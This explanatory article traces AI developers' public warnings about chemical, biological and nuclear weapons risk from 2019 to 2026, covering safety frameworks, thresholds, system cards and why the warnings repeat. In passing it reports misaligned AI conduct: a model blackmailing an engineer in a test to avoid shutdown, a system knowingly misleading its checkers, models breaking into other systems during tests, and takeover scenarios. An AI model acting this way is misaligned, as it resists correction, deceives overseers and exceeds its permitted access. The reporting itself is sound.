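# Public warnings about AI and weapons of mass destruction: why they are repeated and how people respond

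## What is an AI misuse warning, and who is it for?

An AI misuse warning is a public statement that people could use an AI system to cause serious harm on purpose. The most prominent warnings concern weapons of mass destruction. For years, AI developers, biosecurity experts (who work to prevent deliberate or accidental outbreaks of disease) and commentators have said that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Many of the warnings come from companies that build these models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Critics reply that the warnings are repetitive, based on weak evidence, or good for business.

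Much of the argument turns on terms that the companies define in their own policy documents and that journalists then use more loosely.

### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse is when a person deliberately causes harm with the help of an AI system. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues aims that its makers or users did not intend. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two by who has the bad intent. It is misuse when a hacker gets a chatbot's help to attack a power grid, and misalignment when a system confidently gives its human checkers answers that it has the information to recognise as false.

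Misuse and misalignment therefore need different remedies. To prevent misuse, a developer tries to keep dangerous abilities from bad actors by training the model to refuse, watching for suspicious requests and restricting access. To address misalignment, the developer has to train and supervise the system better, and guard against it much as a firm guards against an untrusted insider. Progress on one problem can set back the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that reliably serves its user's goals can also help a terrorist.

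Press coverage often mixes misuse with misalignment. In a Fortune article, *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk*, Nolan (2025) described Anthropic's new weapons safeguards for Claude Opus 4 under the subheading "Model misuse". The same passage mentioned that the model had blackmailed an engineer in a controlled test to avoid being shut down. This is an example of misalignment, because no user had asked for blackmail. The two are probably mixed because developers publish both kinds of finding in the same documents, so reporters find them a few pages apart. Some scenarios also involve both. For example, Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own code.

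### The terms the companies use

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, the four types of weapon that company safety policies group together. A company's CBRN rules would cover, for example, a chatbot that helped someone prepare a nerve agent attack. Coverage varies between policies despite the shared label. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a threshold for all four, while the weapons thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cover only chemical and biological weapons.

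Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available means, such as a search engine. In the pilot study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), some participants attempted a common laboratory procedure with ChatGPT and the internet, while others had only the internet. The gap between the groups would be the uplift, but the study was too small to yield a statistically significant answer. Measured uplift also depends on the comparison. Google compares against a world without generative AI, and OpenAI against the tools of 2021. Organisations also disagree on what the word covers. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND applies it to any gain in human performance, the UK's AI safety institute to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI, which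 rarely uses the term, to changes between model versions. It also matters who receives the help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) distinguishes lone actors, who gain information but still lack skill and equipment, from organised groups, insiders and states. A state may gain little in relative terms, but a small gain could matter more because it has specialists and laboratories.

People can use dual-use knowledge for good or harm. For instance, advice on why a virology experiment failed can help a vaccine researcher or someone trying to grow a pathogen, so a company cannot simply delete the dangerous part of a model's knowledge of biology and keep the rest.

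A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Google's, for example, commits the company to identifying the levels of ability that could pose severe risk, testing for them and preparing safeguards. These policies change often. Anthropic's had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, less than three years after the first version.

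A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds applies to systems that could significantly help a person with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, including the results of its safety tests. In the card for *ChatGPT agent*, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, OpenAI said it would treat the product as having crossed the company's biological and chemical threshold, although it had no definitive evidence of this. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes similar reasoning by Anthropic about Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's tests had not shown that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but the company could not rule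 it out. News that a model has "reached" a threshold may therefore mean only that its developer could no longer rule this out.

### Why biology comes first

Every safety framework that leading AI developers had published by July 2025 referred in some way to biological risk, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). The company gives two reasons for its own focus on this risk. First, a virus can spread far beyond the people first attacked, unlike a weapon with local effects. Second, biotechnology materials and equipment have become cheaper and easier to get, so the need for know-how, which a language model can supply, is now a larger part of the barrier to an attack.

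Nuclear weapons differ in two ways that matter to companies that make language models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, cites the physical obstacles, such as access to fissile material and specialised equipment, and government classification of much of the necessary knowledge. A private company therefore cannot fully study how much its model would help someone build a nuclear weapon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the safety framework behind its best-known warnings, puts nuclear and radiological threats in a lower category for further research, with no threshold of their own.

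OpenAI has a threshold that covers chemical weapons, but it judges biological threats potentially more severe, prioritises biological tests and uses their results as the indicator for both. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 also emphasises biology, with separate sections for biological evaluations and their results, but only one short section for chemical risks and another for radiological and nuclear risks together. The prominence of biology therefore partly reflects a judgement about severity and partly what companies have measured. A lack of warnings about chemical or radiological weapons is weak evidence that AI gives no help with them.

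### A warning taken apart: OpenAI, June 2025

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI announced in a blog post, *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, that it expected upcoming models to reach the "High" level of biological capability in its safety framework. Most of the post is about safeguards. Like other warnings of its kind, it contains claims about ability, likelihood and consequences, as well as promises and requests.

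**Ability.** This part is the most exact, if read with its footnote. A model at the High level could give novices with basic relevant training enough "meaningful assistance" to make a biological or chemical threat. Under the framework, the threats are known ones, and the assistance is measured against unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. A new model could therefore qualify as High while adding little to what rival chatbots already offer.

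*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that "meaningful" is not quantified, so the definition leaves open whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. OpenAI's wording also varies, and the body of its post refers to people with "minimal expertise", a lower bar than basic relevant training. Nolan's summary for Fortune lowered the bar further, to individuals with "no scientific background" creating dangerous agents. It also called High the company's highest risk tier, but the framework has a higher one, "Critical", for models that could help an expert develop a new kind of threat or carry out the whole production process without human intervention.

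**Likelihood.** The probability that a model will reach the threshold is separate from the probability that somebody will then use it in an attack. OpenAI wrote that it "expects" upcoming models to reach the threshold, but gave no date or percentage. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, was a little more specific in an interview for Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), saying that some successors of o3, a model already on the market, would probably reach it. OpenAI's post doesn't estimate the probability of an attack. In it, the company notes that access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier, though not an absolute one, and acknowledges that its assessments rest on assumptions that are hard to test.

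A lack of attacks therefore could not prove the post wrong. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI later placed a model at the High level, and it did so within the year, with ChatGPT agent and then GPT-5. But OpenAI made that decision itself and described it as a precaution. The forecast came true in that the company switched on its safeguards, but this does not show that novices could do what the definition describes.

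**Consequences.** The post refers to "severe harm" but gives no figures. The framework sets the threshold at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. People who read only the post could picture anything from a local poisoning to a pandemic. Heidecke narrowed the range somewhat by telling Axios that the worry was about copying threats experts already know, and that wholly new threats were not yet expected. OpenAI's definition of "severe" also varies between documents. Its governance framework (2026), written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, counts a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

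OpenAI promises not to release a High model until it is "confident the risks have been sufficiently mitigated". The safeguards it describes are training the model to refuse, automated monitoring, human review, account suspensions, and testing by outside experts who try to break the defences. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership rules on them, and a board committee oversees the decision. The company decides for itself what counts as sufficient. Heidecke told Axios that 99% accuracy in stopping harmful use would not be enough and that the company needed "near perfection". That sounded much stricter, but the post contains no such standard.

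OpenAI's requests to others are even less specific. It wants the public and private sectors to strengthen society's biological defences, which "could include" better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, earlier detection of new pathogens and sturdier infrastructure. It doesn't assign any of this work to a particular organisation or set a deadline.

There is a good reason for some of the vagueness. A precise account of what a model can do for an attacker may help attackers, a problem researchers call an information hazard, and OpenAI says it held back details for this reason. This justifies leaving out technical details, but it does not explain the missing date, the missing probability or the undefined "sufficiently", since supplying those would give an attacker little help.

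### Who hears it, and what they can do

The June post has several audiences, and they have very different powers to respond.

Legislators can turn a request into an obligation. The clearest example is DNA screening. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the first serious bipartisan legislation to make this screening mandatory. Legislators can also make companies' claims easier to check. Anthropic has proposed rules that would require large developers to publish a safety framework, a system card with each major model and a risk report at least every six months.

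Customers learn from such a post what they will and will not get. OpenAI told the general public to expect cautious answers to dual-use questions, without practical steps, and said it was developing a way to give vetted institutions fuller access. A drug company can apply for that access or switch to a competitor. OpenAI ended the post by encouraging founders to start biosecurity companies and predicting that safety and security services "will pencil out for investors". An investor can fund such a company, or conclude that OpenAI's next release may be late.

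Scientists can test the claim by helping to evaluate models or trying to defeat their safeguards, and they can also work on defences. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a later programme that gives trusted developers sponsored access to a specialised model for work such as early detection and epidemic modelling.

Government is also an audience as a partner and buyer. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, told Axios in the same round of interviews that the growing power of the models showed why the worldwide construction of AI infrastructure should be "really U.S.-led". Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons*, thought it notable that OpenAI had agreed to a $200 million Defense Department contract the day before it published the post. The timing alone does not establish a motive, but it helps explain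 why some readers look for one.

Members of the public can do the least with a warning. They can press their representatives or stop using a product, but OpenAI doesn't ask them to do anything in its post, and most will see only a headline about it.

Risk communication researchers study how people respond to messages of this sort. They look at how likely and how serious an audience thinks a danger is, whether it trusts the source, and what it then does. They often run experiments that show different versions of a message to randomly assigned groups, and they also compare real warnings about storms or epidemics with the public's behaviour afterwards. One of their central concepts is efficacy, the belief that a protective action works and that one can take it. The June post includes such an action for DNA suppliers but not for ordinary newspaper readers.

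## What have AI developers said about weapons risks since 2019?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and held back the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications". Critics of later warnings often cite this decision as the original false alarm, although it had nothing to do with weapons.

### GPT-2 and fake text, 2019

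*Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) listed misleading news articles, online impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing as dangers. OpenAI based these concerns on the quality of GPT-2's text. After a few tries, the model produced reasonable samples about half the time on subjects well covered in its training data. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped to give the field some time to discuss what should be published.

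OpenAI first released a version of GPT-2 that was 8% of the full size, as MIT Technology Review reported, then progressively larger versions, and the complete model in November 2019. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a newsletter account of the company's review before that final release, OpenAI had found no malicious use of the earlier versions and knew of five other groups that had already replicated the full model. Its research partners had also confirmed that GPT-2's output could seem as credible as New York Times articles.

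In March 2025, OpenAI described its approach to GPT-2 as "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power. It explained in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it had expected human-level AI to arrive in one sudden jump. Fortune (2025) read this as an admission that the critics of 2019 had been right. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the original announcement and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. The 2019 announcement supports Brundage, because it does not mention a sudden jump, and because releasing a model in steps while watching for abuse is close to the gradual approach that OpenAI now recommends.

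The harms on OpenAI's list did occur with later models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio whose dating apps used more than 4,700 AI personas to talk to at least 25,000 people within two weeks.

### Extinction and biology, 2023

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit. They agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They mentioned those two risks to indicate how serious the risk from AI was, and did not claim that AI would help anyone cause either one. They gave no evidence and did not explain how or when AI might cause extinction.

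Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was far more specific when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee two months later, on 25 July. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) placed the concerns of the May statement among long-term risks that "might sound like science fiction". He asked the senators to focus instead on what might happen in two to three years, when people could misuse AI for large-scale destruction, "particularly in the domain of biology".

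Amodei based this on a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts. The study examined whether AI systems could supply the harder steps in making a biological weapon, which require specialised knowledge not found in textbooks or through Google. The systems of the day could supply some of these steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, Amodei saw "a substantial risk" that AI would supply "all the missing pieces" unless suitable safeguards were in place.

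The extrapolation rested on the growth of computing power. Amodei told the senators that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed doubled every one to two years, and that algorithms became about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these rates come to roughly six- to twentyfold growth a year. That figure measures what goes into a model, however, and Amodei did not show how quickly skill in biology would grow as a result. For good security reasons, he described the study only in outline and offered senators private briefings, so the public could not see the data behind the forecast.

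He also said Anthropic had trained its model to be less likely to answer dangerous biology questions and had built systems to catch users who broke its rules. He wanted Congress to tighten control of chips and trained models, require safety tests before release, and fund the science of testing. He warned that strict tests might slow AI development substantially and said "this may be a necessary outcome".

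### Precautionary safeguards, 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic attached a weapons warning to a commercial product when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections in its safety framework. The company said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it had begun preparing these measures while its previous model was still below the threshold. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, described the feared user as a novice terrorist, "someone like Timothy McVeigh", the Oklahoma City bomber, who could make a far more destructive weapon with the model's help.

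Anthropic installed classifiers, separate AI programs that read a user's requests and the model's answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. It paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model past its safeguards. It also added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run Claude without any protections. The company reserved the right to relax these safeguards if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

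OpenAI followed in July, when it treated ChatGPT agent as having reached the "High" level of biological capability, a month after forecasting that upcoming models would do so. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) argued mainly that earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of the threshold and that several small improvements could carry a model across it even if none looked important alone, so a company that waited for one clear jump might never see one.

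ChatGPT agent's test results were mixed. It did no better than its predecessors on a virology troubleshooting test, although all of them beat the average human score. It scored highest of the models compared on a test of correcting faulty laboratory procedures, but below the median of 19 PhD scientists. Seven invited experts rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10, but also found errors that could make someone with moderate experience lose months of work.

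When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, it used the same sentence about lacking "definitive evidence" and taking "a precautionary approach", so people who read both documents had good reason to find the warning repetitive.

### Amodei's essay, January 2026

By the start of 2026, Amodei was discussing in more detail who might attack and why. *The Adolescence of Technology* argues that a person able to release a plague today is probably a highly trained biologist with a career to lose. Such people rarely want to kill at random, and those who do usually lack the skill. Amodei wrote that a capable AI system could break this link between ability and restraint by guiding an ordinary person through a long process and helping when something went wrong.

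In the essay, Amodei also recounts his argument with sceptics. In 2023, he recalled, they had said that everything a chatbot could tell an attacker was already on Google. He replied that some crucial know-how never was, and that by the end of that year models were supplying part of it. Sceptics then objected that models could not help with the whole process. He answered that, by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested substantial uplift in several areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". That is the most specific number in any of these public statements, but it is hard to interpret without the starting probability, because a very small chance can still be very small after tripling.

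Amodei thought the best objection, which he seldom heard, was that people able to use such help might not want it. A biological attack takes months of patience, may infect the attacker, and is hard to aim. He said he would bet against an attack happening right after one became widely possible, but he worried about the total risk across millions of people and several years.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted governments to start with transparency laws, and thought the time for legislation aimed specifically at biological weapons "may be approaching soon". He said Anthropic's classifiers made up close to 5% of the cost of running some models, and that no law required competitors to take on the same expense.

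### Claude Mythos, April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic went further than it had with Claude Opus 4 and withheld a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public, though because of the danger of cyberattacks rather than weapons of mass destruction. The company announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model could outdo "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems first. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

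This was mainly a cyber warning, with much stronger evidence than the GPT-2 announcement. Anthropic had used Mythos to find thousands of serious flaws that developers did not know about. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. Maintainers had already fixed both flaws, so outsiders could examine the faults and the repairs. For flaws still awaiting repair, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes that would later prove what it had known. Simon Willison (2026), an independent software developer, wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the restriction "sounds necessary to me".

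Nobody can safely demonstrate a pathogen and then issue a patch, as they can with a software flaw. Even so, people warning about biological risks soon began to cite Mythos. Chivers (2026), in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, quoted a safety expert who feared "a 'Mythos' moment for AI and Bio". In October 2026, Anthropic widened access to its most capable models by letting security professionals apply for three levels of permission.

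### Five biology cases and a week of alarm, September 2026

Most earlier warnings concerned what models might enable, but on 10 September 2026 Anthropic published accounts of what some users had done. Its misuse report covered December 2025 to August 2026 and dealt mostly with hacking, surveillance, fraud and conventional weapons, but it included five biology cases. Anthropic believed it was the first company to publish evidence of this kind about its own platform.

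In two cases, users tried to study how dangerous viruses might become more dangerous. One sought help with a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, at a military institute, and Anthropic's classifier blocked the requests. The other, a researcher, spent weeks planning work on bird flu but could use only Claude's weakest models, which Anthropic judged had given mainly clerical help. A third user had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox, which took about an hour. The project aimed to weaken a virus, and the classifier did not block it. The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, which can also lead to medicines, and the classifier mostly allowed that work too.

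The users had hidden their locations or reached Claude through resellers, and Anthropic banned their accounts. In the venom and toxin cases, it cited its ban on use from certain countries as the reason. Anthropic thought the cases showed that state-linked researchers were evading its controls to do dual-use work, not that an attack with Claude's help was imminent. It did not accuse anybody of building a weapon, and it wrote of the scientists involved, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

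Anthropic's concern had also shifted to sophisticated users. Its 2025 safeguards were meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons. Anthropic now wrote that its 2025 models had been "well below" the point of meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it could no longer say this of its current models. Its assessment of the 2025 models does not retract the 2025 warning, which was about novices.

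Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted an NBC News report that Anthropic had found no concrete instance of a scientist with a nefarious purpose. It also quoted Representative Greg Casar's response that the country was "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction".

The report appeared amid wider warnings about AI. Earlier that week Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned and described fears within the industry that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon accused the companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without regard for the danger. Other researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then made similar statements. On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to slow down. According to the Associated Press article *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*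 (ABC News, 2026), he warned that a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) could be capable of seizing control of the internet within six to twelve months unless companies spent more time on safeguards.

Amodei's scenario was about misalignment, as was much of the wider alarm. It followed a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The biology cases were about misuse, but news outlets combined the two subjects. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* included a video about Coxon with its report on the five cases, so a reader could easily have taken everything that week for a single warning.

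### Google, Meta and the sceptics

Anthropic and OpenAI have made the most prominent announcements, but other developers share their worry. Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, signed the 2023 statement, and Google's safety framework has a threshold for CBRN weapons. A DeepMind researcher quoted by Chivers made the usual dual-use point that information for making a vaccine can also help to "create a bioweapon".

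Meta long took the opposite view. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until late 2025 and probably the best-known sceptic inside a large developer, dismissed fears that AI would wipe out humanity. A week before Amodei's testimony, Meta released the weights of its Llama 2 model for download. Amodei told the senators that bad actors might repurpose such open models once they became powerful enough. A developer cannot withdraw a model that people have already copied. Meta has since moved closer to its rivals' position. Its safety framework, published in 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons. Alexandr Wang, who now leads its AI work, signed an open letter on AI and biological weapons in June 2026, along with Hassabis, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman.

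Agreement seems to be even wider in private. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in July 2026 that its reporters ask almost every AI leader which risk worries them most, and that almost all name a deadly engineered pathogen. Axios called this plausible rather than likely, and noted that some of the field's leading optimists reject doom scenarios. The answers are anonymous, so readers cannot tell how many people gave them or how they were phrased.

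### Is it the same warning each time?

The table separates what was new in each statement from what the speaker had said before.

| Date | Statement | Danger | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI on GPT-2 | Fake text | A safeguard: release in stages |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | Extinction, cause unspecified | No evidence; agreement among rival companies |
| July 2023 | Amodei to the Senate | Mainly biology | A forecast for two to three years ahead; a summary of unpublished tests |
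| May 2025 | Anthropic on Claude Opus 4 | CBRN weapons | A safeguard: classifiers and tighter security |
| July 2025 | OpenAI on ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry | Test results, and OpenAI's first use of its "High" safeguards |
| August 2025 | OpenAI on GPT-5 | Biology and chemistry | Very little: the same classification and wording for another model |
| January 2026 | Amodei's essay | Mainly biology | A rough test result: success perhaps two or three times as likely |
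| April 2026 | Anthropic on Mythos | Cyberattacks | A test result that outsiders could check; restricted access |
| September 2026 | Anthropic's misuse report | Several, including biology | Observed cases, without proof of harmful intent |
| September 2026 | Coxon and Amodei | Mainly misalignment | Forecasts for 2027 and 2030 |

The criticism that these warnings are repetitive is therefore fair about their wording but much weaker about their content. GPT-5's biological warning added almost nothing to the one for ChatGPT agent. Developers also often stop just short of a definite claim, so people who read only the headlines will hear for years that the danger is nearly here. In 2023 Amodei saw "the first, nascent signs of risk", in 2025 Anthropic could not rule out the danger, and in January 2026 Amodei thought models were "likely now approaching" it.

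In 2026, Amodei wrote that models might already have the necessary knowledge, rather than again placing the danger two or three years away. The evidence also changed, coming first from a private study, then from published tests, and then from real users. Two of the best-known episodes, GPT-2 and Mythos, were not about biological or chemical weapons, so they are poor examples of the same weapons warning being repeated.

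### How the dated forecasts have fared

Most of the statements don't say when their predictions should come true, so they cannot be scored as right or wrong. The most important exception is Amodei's 2023 forecast, whose deadline fell between July 2025 and July 2026.

Amodei's forecast was right about the direction and reasonable about the timing, but nobody has publicly shown that AI can supply "all the missing pieces". In September 2025 Anthropic published trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Expert graders gave much higher scores to people who had both the internet and Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards than to those who had only the internet, and found far fewer critical failures in their plans. The trials tested only written plans. In a 2024 laboratory pilot, Anthropic had found no uplift from an earlier Claude model, but the pilot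 involved only eight people and basic procedures. Halfway through the forecast period, Amodei still described models as approaching the point where someone with a science or engineering degree, but no biology degree, could complete the whole process with their help.

Amodei predicted that AI could enable a biological attack if companies did not install safeguards. Several companies did install them, so the absence of an attack does not show whether he was right. In January 2026 he noted that attackers had already used language models, though not in biological attacks.

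Amodei also warned about cybersecurity in 2023, though with less emphasis, and that forecast proved more accurate. Mythos appeared within the three years he had given, and others could examine the software flaws it found and the fixes for them.

When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 3.7, it also said that its next models might need stronger protections, and it applied them within months. Like OpenAI's June 2025 forecast, this is weak evidence of foresight, because the company's own actions made the prediction come true.

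Nolan (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic, the company behind Mythos, was also worried about large-scale, AI-driven cyberattacks before the end of the year. That has largely happened. In its September report, Anthropic described criminals who used AI to break into a software provider and take data from about 200 of its customers, and Russian-linked spies whose AI agents rebuilt their malware whenever security products detected it. The attackers in the report's hacking cases used Anthropic's less powerful models rather than Mythos, so keeping Mythos from the public could not have stopped these attacks.

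The September 2026 forecasts cannot be judged yet. Amodei's forecast about a takeover of the internet covers March to September 2027, and the fear Coxon described extends to the end of the decade. Axios also reported estimates from 272 researchers outside the companies, who put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and similar mass harm by 2030 at 12%, even with efforts to reduce the risk. They defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. If none happens by 2030, that will be the outcome they considered most likely.

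## Why are the warnings repeated?

AI developers would repeat their warnings about weapons even if none of them wanted the attention. Their own policies call for a weapons assessment at each release, and the tests are rarely conclusive, so developers repeat the same caution with the next model. Disclosure laws, unmet requests and news coverage add to the repetition. These reasons apply whether or not the speaker is sincere, and whatever commercial motives a company may also have.

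### Every release brings an assessment

Each of Anthropic's system cards includes a judgement on chemical and biological weapons. The company published four cards between 9 June and 1 September 2026. One included a finding on weapons even though Anthropic said the model it covered, Claude Sonnet 5, "does not advance our capability frontier". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also requires the company to publish a risk report on its models every three to six months, plus an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable one.

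OpenAI has a similar routine. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), the company said it was "treating Sol, Terra and Luna as High capability" for biological and chemical risk. These are the three models in the GPT-5.6 family. OpenAI had used the same sentence in the card for a limited preview, and it repeated the sentence almost unchanged in its August card for updated versions of Sol and Luna. *Deployment safety*, the company's list of safety documents, has separate entries even for modest updates such as GPT-6.1 Terra. Other developers run comparable tests. In *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes testing for help with CBRN weapons as an emerging practice across the field.

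Regular model releases can lead to repeated warnings even when there are no new findings. Suppose four developers each release five models a year and publish a weapons assessment with every one, but none of the new models is any better at biology than the one before it. The public would still receive 20 official statements a year, or about one every two and a half weeks, that a chatbot might help someone make a weapon. If three news outlets covered each statement, there would be 60 articles.

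Once a developer has placed one model above a threshold, it has little reason to place a stronger successor below it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, bases part of its argument on the model being generally more capable than predecessors already treated as above the threshold. Anthropic adds that it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the matching safeguards are already in place. That is a sensible use of its staff, but later statements can therefore carry less information than the first.

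The release cycle explains why the documents appear better than why the warnings get publicity. Anthropic's September card is more than 200 pages long, and few people will come across its weapons section by accident. OpenAI's June 2025 blog post and Amodei's 2026 essay didn't accompany a particular model, so publishing them was a separate choice.

### Why the wording barely changes

A developer often switches on its strictest safeguards because it can no longer rule a danger out, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. It acts this early because leaving out necessary safeguards would do far more harm than adding unnecessary ones. If the harm were a hundred times greater, the developer should add them once it thinks there is more than about a 1% chance that the model is dangerous. A company that put the chance at 2% and one that put it at 90% would both add the safeguards, and both could truthfully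 publish the same statement that they couldn't rule the danger out.

Recent cards use similar sentences. "High" is OpenAI's threshold for helping novices, and "CB-1" is Anthropic's threshold for known chemical or biological weapons. The September entries come from Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Date | Developer | Model | Wording on biological and chemical weapons |
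|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | "we have chosen to take a precautionary approach" |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | "we treat the model as having 'CB-1' capabilities" |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | "treating Sol, Terra and Luna as High capability" |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | "we treat the model as having CB-1 capabilities" |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | "difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold" |
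| September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | "should thus be precautionarily treated as High" |

The word "treat" describes the company's decision and leaves open what the model can do. OpenAI added that further laboratory studies "may ultimately change this conclusion" about Astra. OpenAI also scored the tests cautiously. Astra refused many of the questions, and OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers to estimate the most the model might be capable of. On one of the four tests for the High threshold, Astra passed the cutoff only because of this adjustment.

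The summary of Anthropic's September card leaves out a hedge that appears in the detailed chapter. In the summary, the company judges that Mythos 5.1 "has CB-1 capabilities". In the chapter, it says this is difficult to determine and concludes that the model's abilities "may cross" the threshold. A reporter who read only the summary could fairly report the stronger claim.

Each new threshold gives developers another occasion to say that their models have not reached it but perhaps soon will. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which is above CB-1, is for a model that could substitute for the rare specialists needed to design new weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Google has added a tier below its existing thresholds. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary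 on the change, the new tier triggers an assessment when a risk becomes significant but has not reached the critical level.

Developers use similar language outside biology. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that "confidently ruling out" its threshold for automated AI research was becoming increasingly difficult. OpenAI announced that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities", and by September it had concluded that Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. So this cautious wording sometimes comes before a definite finding. For biological weapons, however, both companies were still using it more than a year after they first adopted it.

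### What the law now requires

Some of this reporting is now compulsory under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. The act's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with CBRN weapons.

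SB 53 also covers models that the public never sees. By default, large developers must send the state's emergency services office a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but 24 hours to alert an authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This rule probably encourages companies to reuse wording, since their lawyers will feel safest with a sentence they have already used for an earlier model release.

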